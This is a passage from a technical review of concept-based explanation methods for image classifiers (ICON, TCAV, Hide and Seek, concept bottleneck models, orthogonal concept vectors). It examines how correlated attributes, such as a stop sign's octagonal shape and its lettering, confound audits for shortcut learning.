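If the unit responds only to A, ICON is the only rule that gets both shares right. If it responds to both attributes, ICON gives B a tenth of A's share, although B has nearly the same effect. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show which attribute the shared variance belongs to. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, but an audit that uses it can miss a shortcut that correlates with a slightly stronger attribute.

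When two attributes always coincide, the result is arbitrary. "Octagonal" and "stop" have identical columns in the GTSRB labels, so they get identical weights, and whichever the software puts first gets the whole share. If the user includes the class, as the researchers advise, "stop sign" is a third identical column. A careful user could notice the tied weights, which ICON reports, and treat the three columns as one group, but the labels can't be used to tell them apart.

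### Simulated images and skin photographs

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues generated small images from 16 visual attributes, such as the position and colour of a shape. They created 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. Another 60 had no effect but were each correlated with one of those 15, with a coefficient of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They measured each concept's true importance by using the generator to set the concept to each of its values and recording how much the layer's activations changed.

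An audit of 90 trained networks used 500 images and 30 concepts for each network. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to concepts with no effect rose by a factor of 8 to 12. For ICON, the factor was 1.0 to 1.2. ICON still misplaced 34% of the total importance in one hidden layer and 22% in the next, while the best of seven other methods misplaced 52% and 39%. At the output, partial $R^2$ was slightly more accurate than ICON.

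The simulation suits ICON's rule because the 15 concepts with a real effect were independent of each other. Whenever two concepts correlated, at most one of them affected the image, so giving the shared variance to the stronger one was usually right. The experiment doesn't cover the middle column of the table, where a network responds to both of two correlated attributes. It also tests correlations only up to 0.6, and the most strongly correlated pairs in the sign and bird benchmarks exceed that.

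The skin cancer test included much higher correlations. The researchers trained a network on skin photographs without microscope artefacts. They then made nine auditing datasets by adding an artificial artefact, resembling the view through a microscope lens, to some of the test photographs of melanoma. The correlation between artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In all nine datasets, ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Two versions of TCAV gave high scores that fluctuated.

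In a similar test with a timestamp, ICON again stayed below 1%, while TCAV with a classifier's vector ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the auditing dataset.

ICON also detected a real shortcut. The researchers trained ten networks with the microscope artefact in 0 to 90% of the melanoma photographs, and the artefact's share of the explained variance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. However, they ran this check on only one auditing dataset, where the correlation between the artefact and the diagnosis was 0.30. At 0.94, the two nearly coincide, and ICON might attribute a real shortcut's effect to the diagnosis. The tests show that ICON raises few false alarms at high correlations, but they don't show whether it still detects shortcuts there.

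The expected importance of zero is also an assumption. A network can react to an artefact that was absent from its training data, for instance because the artefact covers part of the skin. Adding the artefact to photographs without melanoma and checking whether the predictions change would test this directly.

Two applications of ICON to brain scans included independent checks of its explanations. In one, a network predicted binge drinking with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered its accuracy to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

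Another network predicted age. The probe ranked employment status as the most important attribute after age itself, while ICON assigned it almost no importance. A statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the predictions after controlling for age and the other attributes under test. The researchers also wanted to test the network on people whose employment status was unrelated to their age, but, as with the traffic signs, the data lacked some of the combinations they needed. For example, none of the youngest participants were retired.

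### The same network explained with two image collections

Rane and colleagues deliberately changed the correlations in their auditing datasets. In ordinary use, the correlations change whenever someone picks a different image collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this choice. They explained one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal.

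One type of explanation predicted the network's output from each image's concept labels. The most important concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room, a difference that these percentages don't capture.

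The CAVs from the two collections also differed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 across 32 concepts that were common enough to test. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the difference between the vectors may be estimation noise, because many directions in a large layer can separate the same images. Comparing vectors from two halves of one collection would measure that noise.

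Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images that resemble the network's training data. This avoids explanations such as attributing a corn field to dogs in an unrelated image collection, but it also preserves the training data's correlations. A CAV for "octagonal" made from GTSRB images follows this advice and still can't be distinguished from one for "stop". Finding out which of two correlated attributes a network uses requires images that have one attribute without the other, even if such images were rare in the training data.

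### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

All of these methods need a list of attributes, and a shortcut may not be on it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can still reveal a problem in that case. Its example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee x-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

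The researchers trained networks on x-rays and dog photographs after adding a shortcut (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every class and all three shortcuts.

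TCAV detected the tag and stripe shortcuts when the researchers tested them as concepts, but it was less effective for the blur. This test required knowing the shortcut in advance. Without using that knowledge, the researchers could not reliably tell spurious networks from normal ones by comparing their explanations for ordinary images, with any of the methods.

A study that asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier gave a similar result. Nobody detected the shortcuts reliably without a warning about them. TCAV was the only method that helped participants who had been warned, and it helped only with visible shortcuts.

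TCAV can test only concepts for which someone has already collected examples, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't reveal an attribute nobody thought to test. ICON's unexplained share is a small improvement because it indicates that something may be missing. But in ordinary hidden layers the unexplained share is 80%, so one more unlisted shortcut would be hard to notice.

### Changing the image and watching the output

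Adebayo and colleagues could grade the explanations only because they had a more direct test, which was to change the image and check whether the prediction changed. If the edit changes only one attribute, such an *intervention* doesn't depend on how often two attributes occur together in the auditing dataset. Concept removal accuracy applies the same idea to a concept predictor's scores.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) is an early study of this distinction for image backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds named the object's class correctly 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine classes. The background therefore helps predict the class, but a network trained on whole images might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers put objects on new backgrounds, taken from images of either the same class or a random one. The *background gap* is the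 difference in accuracy between these two sets.

Both sets in this comparison consist of edited images. If cutting out an object leaves a visible edge, the edge appears on both backgrounds, so its effect on accuracy should largely cancel out. The accuracy gap between the sets then reflects the content of the background. If edited images were compared with untouched originals, the edge could also contribute to the gap.

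### Hiding one attribute at a time

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, published in October, automate the intervention for any attribute that someone can describe in words. Their method needs neither attribute labels nor access to the inside of the network. It relies on SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For the attribute "smiling" and the class "male", it works as follows:

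1. Turn a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector, and find the 50 images in a collection that match it best.
2. Divide each image into small patches and select those that match the phrase unusually well, about 7% of the image. For a smile, these should lie around the mouth.
3. Cover the selected patches in one of seven ways: blur, black, white, a neutral colour, a shifted hue, noise, or blurred noise. Keep the version that best removes the attribute according to SigLIP.
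4. Run the network on both versions and subtract the probabilities.

If $x_i$ is the original and $\tilde{x}_i$ the covered version, the score is the average change in the probability $M$ of the class, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the changes:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \big[ M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i) \big]$$

Dividing by $s$ lowers the score of attributes with erratic results, so an attribute with a small, consistent effect can rank above one with a larger, less consistent effect. If covering an attribute lowers the probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attribute scores 2. If covering it lowers the probability by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, it scores 1.

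Tokas and colleagues compared the scores with a reference ranking for 26 CelebA attributes and two classes, "male" and "attractive". For a ResNet-18, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.615, against 0.319 for TCAV. It was 0.507 against 0.213 for one newer network and 0.421 against 0.192 for another. On photographs of everyday scenes, both correlations were lower, at 0.315 and 0.030 (TCAV) for the ResNet-18.

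The reference ranking favours *Hide and Seek* because it also comes from covering the attribute and measuring the change in probability. The main differences are that the reference ranking uses existing outlines to locate the region in the CelebA images and always covers it in black. If a black patch over the mouth changes the probability for reasons unrelated to the smile, the same error can appear in both rankings and count as agreement.

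*Hide and Seek* acknowledges this problem and reports a second test that doesn't use the reference. The researchers trained networks on images with a coloured block that revealed the class, and increased the proportion of images with a block from 0 to 100%. As a network comes to rely on the block, real attributes such as a smile should matter less. The average size of the *Hide and Seek* scores followed this expected decline closely, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and -0.42, neither significant.

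This is better evidence that the method measures use, but it concerns only the average over all attributes, so it doesn't show that the scores distinguish one attribute from another. The comparison also disadvantages TCAV, because its score depends only on the signs of the derivatives and need not fall when they all shrink.

Covering one region of an image works well for separating correlated attributes that appear in different places. Nearly everyone with a necktie in CelebA is a man, but covering the tie leaves the face visible, so any change in output comes from the tie or from the covering itself. Tokas and colleagues also applied the method to ten image-captioning models. In nine of them, a tie was among the 20 objects, out of 79, that most shifted the output toward words such as "he" and "man".

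The covering method is much less reliable for attributes in the same place. Covering a smile also covers any lipstick or moustache, so a network that recognises women by their lipstick could get a strong score for "smiling". Shifting the hue might help because it changes the colour but not the shape, but SigLIP selects the type of covering and may also confuse correlated attributes. The researchers warn that they can't guarantee that each score concerns only one attribute. The method doesn't apply to attributes without a location, such as lighting.

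Every type of covering also leaves traces in the image. A black or white patch is a striking object, and blur often preserves the region's average colour. A simple control is to cover an unrelated area of the same size and subtract its effect, as Saralajew and colleagues did when they blurred parts of birds. On a stop sign, one could paint over the letters in red, but covering the octagon would also cover the letters.

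### Traffic signs with typical and random backgrounds

Computer-generated images have no traces of editing, because the program renders each version from scratch. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) used such images to create training data with and without a correlation. They rendered 82 German traffic signs, including all 43 from GTSRB, in front of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes.

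In the correlated version, each sign stood where German traffic rules make it most likely, so wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the uncorrelated version, the scene was chosen at random. Each version had three levels of variation in camera angle, making six datasets, each with 41,000 training and 49,200 test images. The table gives the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-Small network on signs seen from the front, averaged over three training runs.

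| Training backgrounds | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Accuracy on typical backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| random | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| typical | 99.80% | 99.89% |

The network trained on typical backgrounds was 0.09 percentage points less accurate on random backgrounds than on typical ones. But the network trained on random backgrounds, which could not have learned any link between sign and scene, was also 0.05 points less accurate on them. The learned correlation therefore accounts for the remaining 0.04 points, or about 20 of the 49,200 test images.

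Across all three networks and camera settings, networks trained on typical backgrounds were slightly more accurate on typical backgrounds than networks trained on random ones. The signs were so easy to recognise that the networks could classify them with little use of the background. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding snow, fog and more obstructions to make the test harder.

They also checked whether saliency maps reveal when a network uses the background. Their *pixel ratio* is the share of positive saliency that falls on the sign, the same kind of measure Alshami and colleagues applied to parts of birds. For the network in the table, the ratio under Kernel SHAP, a saliency method, was 0.66 after training on random backgrounds and 0.63 after training on typical ones. The ratio was lower with typical backgrounds in eight of nine comparisons using Kernel SHAP and seven of nine using Grad-CAM.

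The maps therefore usually detect the correlation, but the pixel ratio of a single network is weak evidence on its own. After training on random backgrounds, a third of the saliency still fell outside the sign, even though the background contained no information about the class. The choice of saliency method also affected the ratio far more than the correlation did. For a ResNet-50 trained on the same random backgrounds, the ratio was 0.74 with Kernel SHAP and 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

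Some of the saliency may fall outside the sign because a network needs the surroundings to detect the sign's outline. To test this, the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, so that the outline couldn't help tell the classes apart. The pixel ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08. These networks also distinguished only 25 classes instead of 82, so the shape may not account for the whole increase.

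Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't a fault in itself. Wildlife warning signs are correlated with the countryside on real roads too, so a network that uses this correlation may be slightly more accurate there. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the network should handle signs in unusual places.

Conclusions from rendered images also depend on how well those images match photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) describes the rendering system behind the six datasets. A network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and scratches, and the renderer simulates lighting, blur and camera noise, but not the way real signs reflect headlights. The system also largely removes any link between the type of sign and its damage, such as a particular kind of dirt on wildlife warnings, so tests on these images would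 not show that a network had learned such a link from photographs.

The system starts from flat drawings and can add wear to signs of any shape, so it could also render an octagon without letters and a round sign with the word "stop". If a network trained on GTSRB gave a high "stop sign" output for the octagon and a low one for the round sign, this would be good evidence that it relies on shape. Low outputs for both would be harder to interpret, because the network might need the shape and the word together, or it might respond unpredictably to signs that don't exist on German roads.

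## Ways to break or account for the correlations

A developer who finds that a model or a concept vector confuses two attributes can change the images, the model or the vector. Only new images add information that distinguishes the two attributes. Every other remedy needs existing images that show one attribute without the other. These remedies include giving independent samples more weight and, on CUB, using image-level labels and small patches to weaken the species shortcut.

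The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five ways to repair networks that rely on a shortcut, and the same limit applies. If the shortcut and the class always coincide, only the method that generates the missing images can still be used.

### Recombined traffic signs

For *Attack logics, not outputs*, researchers in Lübeck generated 7,227 small images of signs, most of which would not be used on real roads. Each image combines one of five shapes, one of five colour schemes and one symbol on a random background. They include a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular sign with a speed limit of 100.

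Every shape is equally common, so about 1,445 images are octagons. If the program pairs shapes and symbols at random, four out of five images with the word "stop" are not octagons, and most octagons have a different symbol. The phi coefficient of the two attributes is then close to 0, and the set has both of these kinds of images, which GTSRB lacks.

Free pairing doesn't remove correlations between attributes in the same group. As with the colour vectors in Elements, a difference-of-means vector for "octagonal" still contains the other four shapes, each with a weight of -0.25. This matters less, because no real sign has two shapes.

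The researchers used these images only as a probe dataset for networks trained on GTSRB. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept in the networks' activations. Probing with these images can separate the two concept vectors, but not if a network has learned the two attributes as one. The table gives the F1 scores for five networks on recombined images.

| Network | octagonal | "stop" |
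|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| M3 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Vision Transformer | 1.00 | 0.20 |

All five networks encode the outline well enough for a classifier to find it without the word. The low scores for "stop" could mean that most of the networks barely encode the letters, but the word's rarity could also explain them. The set guarantees only 15 images per symbol. If "stop" has exactly 15, a classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other images would make 13 or 14 correct detections and 72 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.27.

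It is unclear whether these classifiers detect the same things in photographs. A generated sign looks different from a blurred photograph taken from a moving car, and a network trained without any blue, diamond-shaped stop signs may respond to one unusually. GTSRB can't settle this, so a proper test would need photographs of octagons with covered letters or a foreign word.

To narrow the gap, the researchers mixed some of the original GTSRB data into the probe dataset. This could bring back the correlation between the word "stop" and the octagonal shape. If the mix had 100 real stop signs and 15 recombined images with the word, 3 of them octagonal, then 103 of the 115 images with "stop" (about 90%) would be octagonal. Leaving the real stop signs out of the mix would avoid the problem.

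### Retraining networks to follow rules

The same researchers used the concept classifiers to retrain their networks. Ordinary adversarial training changes the pixels of an image slightly so that the network gets the class wrong, and then trains the network on the changed image with the correct label. The usual way to find such a change is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the error. The new method searches instead for a change that makes the outputs break a rule, such as

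$$\text{stop sign} \iff \text{octagonal} \wedge \text{red} \wedge \text{"stop"}$$

An altered image breaks this rule if the network still classifies it as a stop sign but the concept classifier no longer detects an octagon.

One test added a coloured 5-by-5-pixel square to every GTSRB image, with a different colour for each class. A network could then classify the images by the colour of the square and ignore the sign. The table gives the F1 scores on the original data.

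| Network | No retraining | PGD | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |

PGD retraining alone achieved nearly all of the recovery. The rule-based method added between 0.5 and 2 points for three networks and nothing for the other two. Even this gain may have little to do with the squares, because the rule-based method also beat PGD on GTSRB without them, by the same 2 points for ResNet-8 and by about half as much as in the table for VGG-16 and the Vision Transformer. The rule-based method also gave less protection against PGD attacks. The Vision Transformer scored 0.676 on attacked images after rule-based retraining and 0.885 after PGD retraining.

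The results also don't show that the retrained networks follow the rules. The concept classifiers stayed fixed while the networks changed, and for VGG-16 the F1 score for "stop" fell from 0.98 to 0.02. The researchers warn that a network can satisfy a rule trivially if the classifiers never detect the concepts.

Another drawback of the rule for stop signs is that it requires the word "stop", so a network that followed it exactly would reject a stop sign with snow over the letters.

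### Generating the missing images from the model's mistakes

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* is the method in the *Reproducibility study* that still works when the correlation is perfect. An image generator makes the smallest realistic change that flips a network's decision, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Suppose a network that should detect smiles relies on a watermark. The generator changes the watermark, the teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, and the training set gains a combination of watermark and expression that it lacked.

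The same loop could in principle work for a concept predictor. If changing only the letters lowered the "octagonal" score, a teacher would still label the new image as an octagon, making it an independent sample. However, a person has to check the images, and the generator has to keep them close to its training data. A generator trained only on German signs might not produce an octagon without the word, because its training data contains none.

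### Separate modules for separate concepts

As shown earlier, training one model per concept doesn't help when two concepts have identical labels. But it does make it easier to add new images, because each new dataset needs labels for only one sign attribute, rather than for all the attributes a single model would predict.

Heidemann and colleagues used this advantage in their 2024 modular sign classifier, which has a separate ResNet-18 for each attribute. The classifier compares the modules' scores with the list of attributes for each class and picks the closest class. It classified 97.66% of the test images correctly. They then retrained four weak modules with extra images from African, Arabic and Belgian collections. Balanced accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.5% for the exclamation mark and from 84.5% to 89.2% for the arrow pointing down and left. The other two modules gained two to three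 points, and class accuracy rose to 97.83%. Only the gain for the exclamation mark was larger than the variation between training runs.

The researchers chose these modules for their low accuracy, but low accuracy does not reliably indicate correlation problems. The module for the word "stop" was the most accurate, at 99.996%, yet a module that responded only to the octagon would be just as accurate on GTSRB. Counting independent samples would be a better way to find the modules that most need new images.

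Heidemann and colleagues also changed the attribute list. The yield sign had differed from most warning signs in only one attribute, its lack of a symbol, so one missed symbol could turn a warning into "yield". Splitting "triangular" into upward and downward triangles raised the difference to three attributes. With up to 5% of the concept labels flipped at random, predictions for the yield sign became much more robust.

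This protection depends on the modules making separate mistakes. Randomly flipping labels produces separate mistakes by design, but two modules that respond to the same visual cue would tend to fail on the same image. In the split, the downward triangle also appears only on the yield sign, so testing on GTSRB can't show whether the triangle module has learned the triangle or something else about that sign.

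### A model that represents the dependence

A bottleneck model can also keep the correlations and make use of them. In a standard model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds a set of $K$ hidden groups, each standing for a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. The concepts are independent within a group, and the model mixes the groups:

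$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{j} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1 - p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1 - c_j}$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to group $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that group. When a user supplies the true values for a set $S$ of concepts, the group probabilities change by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_k(x, c_S) = \frac{\pi_k(x)\, L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l(x)\, L_l}, \qquad L_k = \prod_{j \in S} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1 - p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1 - c_j}$$

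Suppose that a bird is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. In the first group, the probability of a black crown is 0.9 and that of a black throat is 0.8. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The model initially gives a black throat a probability of 0.45. If the user confirms that the crown is black, the probabilities of the two groups become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$.

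On CUB, this model identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.3% for a standard model with yes/no concepts. After five corrections, its accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the standard model and 87.5% for an earlier model that represents the dependence with a Gaussian distribution. An update takes one to three milliseconds, compared with about a second for the Gaussian model. A training step takes roughly two to three times as long as for a standard model.

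Part of the gain on CUB probably comes from the class-level labels, which make the species determine all 112 attributes. Park tried up to 200 groups, as many as there are species. The groups can therefore nearly reproduce each species' list of attributes, and a few corrected attributes are then enough to identify the right list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also beat the Gaussian model on two collections of everyday images with image-level labels, by 1.5 and 2.6 points averaged over all stages of correction.

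Accounting for the correlations can also reduce the effect of users' mistakes. When a fifth of the answers on CUB were wrong and the models allowed for that error rate, Park's model averaged 93.7% accuracy over the corrections, while the others reached at most 84.0%. When it treated every answer as correct, it did no better than the others.

The drawback is that the model is biased towards combinations of attributes that appear in its training data. Park didn't test it on traffic signs, but GTSRB illustrates the risk. Suppose a user corrects "stop" to "absent" for a snow-covered stop sign. No training image has an octagon without the word, so the correction would favour groups without octagons and lower an "octagonal" score that was right. Park's two leakage tests found no sign that the model passes extra information to the class prediction, but they don't check which part of the image a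 score comes from.

### Making concept vectors orthogonal

The vectors of a finished network can be changed without retraining it. Erogullari and colleagues start from difference-of-means vectors and fine-tune them together so that each pair ends up at a right angle. Let $C$ be a matrix with one concept vector of length 1 in each row. The entries of $CC^\top$ are then the cosine similarities of all pairs, and the loss is

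$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ measures how poorly the vectors fit the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 adds $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ to the second term, and a pair at right angles adds nothing. Users can also give chosen pairs more or less weight.

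Erogullari and colleagues tested this with two networks on CelebA, using vectors for all 40 attributes. Before fine-tuning, the cosine similarities between the vectors followed the correlations in the labels. The vectors for high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth were very similar, and the male and female blocks appeared again. After fine-tuning, nearly all the similarities between different attributes were close to 0.

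The other test used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. The researchers gave each type of beak a matching tail in 70% of the images and one of two other tails in the rest. If the four beaks are equally common, the first beak and its tail have a phi coefficient of about 0.53, so plenty of images contain one without the other. The vectors became nearly orthogonal here too.

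Concept accuracy fell only slightly on average. On CelebA, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly orthogonal vectors that still detected their concepts well. With much larger values, the vectors stayed orthogonal but detection got much worse. The effect also varied by attribute, with "pale skin" gaining the most accuracy and "young" losing the most. High accuracy doesn't show that a vector represents only its own concept.

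### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues tested what the "necktie" vector contains by adding it to the internal representation of an image generator. Their evidence is a few example images, in which the original vector gave the generated faces a moustache and eyeglasses as well as a necktie, while the orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face.

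In a second experiment, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network that came to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. When they used the original vector to remove the timestamp's direction from the network's activations, accuracy on images with a timestamp rose slightly, but accuracy on clean images fell sharply. When they used the orthogonal vector, the network did well on both.

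Hair colour may explain more of this damage than the white box. The box appears in 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, a difference of 40 percentage points. If blond hair is as common in these images as in CelebA as a whole, about 93% of the images with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 9% of those without, a difference of 84 points. Removing the original vector would then remove much of what the network needs to recognise blond hair. Taking all the examples from one class, as the *Reproducibility study* recommends, would bring the difference in hair colour to zero without changing the loss.

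### When orthogonal vectors misdescribe the model

Two concept vectors can be orthogonal and still both be wrong. If a network represents the digits 1 and 2 by orthogonal directions, the difference-of-means vector for "1" contains 0.49 times the direction for "2", which turns it by 26 degrees. The vector for "2" contains 0.83 times the direction for "1", which turns it by 40 degrees. If fine-tuning moves both vectors by the same angle until they are orthogonal, each ends up about 7 degrees from its true direction. The vector for "1" then contains -0.12 times the direction for "2", and the vector for "2" contains 0.12 times the direction for "1". These errors are much smaller, but a TCAV score could still be wrong because it depends only on the signs of directional derivatives.

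A more basic objection is that the network's own directions may not be orthogonal. A smile raises the cheeks, so a network may well use some of the same features for "smiling" and "high cheekbones". If the true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, forcing them to 90 degrees turns each one about 18 degrees away from its true direction. The new vectors look cleaner but describe the network less accurately. The *Reproducibility study* raises a related concern that removing a shortcut's direction preserves performance on clean images only if the shortcut and the genuine features are roughly orthogonal. This may not hold in small datasets or when a network's features overlap.

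Giving some pairs less weight partly addresses the objection, but the user has to know which pairs belong together. The user can't learn this from the cosine similarities, since correlated example images and shared features in the network both raise them. FunnyBirds could help because its program can change a bird's beak without changing the tail. Researchers could then measure how the activations change and compare both versions of the vector with that change.

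An earlier method, *concept whitening* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020), works while the network is training. It adds a layer that transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them so that each chosen axis lines up with the example images for one concept. The network has to use these axes, so they are part of the model and not just a description of it. However, the developer has to train or fine-tune the network with the new layer.

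Whitening is also stricter than orthogonality, because two orthogonal vectors can still give correlated scores. Uncorrelated scores can't both match correlated labels perfectly. If two concepts have a phi of 0.64 and two uncorrelated scores match their labels equally well, each score's correlation with its label is at most 0.94. At a phi of 1, the limit is 0.71.

### Choosing a remedy for three pairs

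The octagonal outline and the word "stop" always coincide in GTSRB, so the developer needs new images. Realistic renderings of octagons without letters and photographs of foreign stop signs with another word would be the most useful. A separate "octagonal" module could train on these without labels for the other attributes, and the developer should keep some of the photographs for testing. Recombined signs are enough for a first look at whether a finished network encodes the outline separately. If no new images are available, it is better to report a single concept, "octagon with the word stop", because orthogonal vectors would separate the two arbitrarily and ICON would attribute everything to one of them.

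GTSRB has signs with both of the digits 1 and 2, only one of them, and neither, so a balanced set of examples can remove the correlation between these digits from the vectors. The developer could take 210 images each of the 120, 100, 20 and 50 km/h signs. Half of the images with a 1 and half of those without a 1 would then have a 2, so a difference-of-means vector for one digit would contain nothing of the other. But the 20 km/h images show only seven physical signs, and every image with a 1 still has a three-digit number. Photographs of more 20 km/h signs would help with the first problem, and photographs of Germany's 10 km/h signs, which are missing from GTSRB, would help with the second.

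CelebA has image-level labels for beards and neckties, and many of its men have only one of the two, so new images aren't necessary. To explain a network, the developer should take all the examples from men, which removes the difference between the sexes from both concept vectors, and then check how often the remaining examples show both attributes. For editing pictures, a necktie vector orthogonal to the beard vector is sensible even if the network's own directions aren't orthogonal, because the aim is to add a necktie and change nothing else. A separate beard classifier, trained on a balanced set of men, could measure whether the edited faces have gained a beard.
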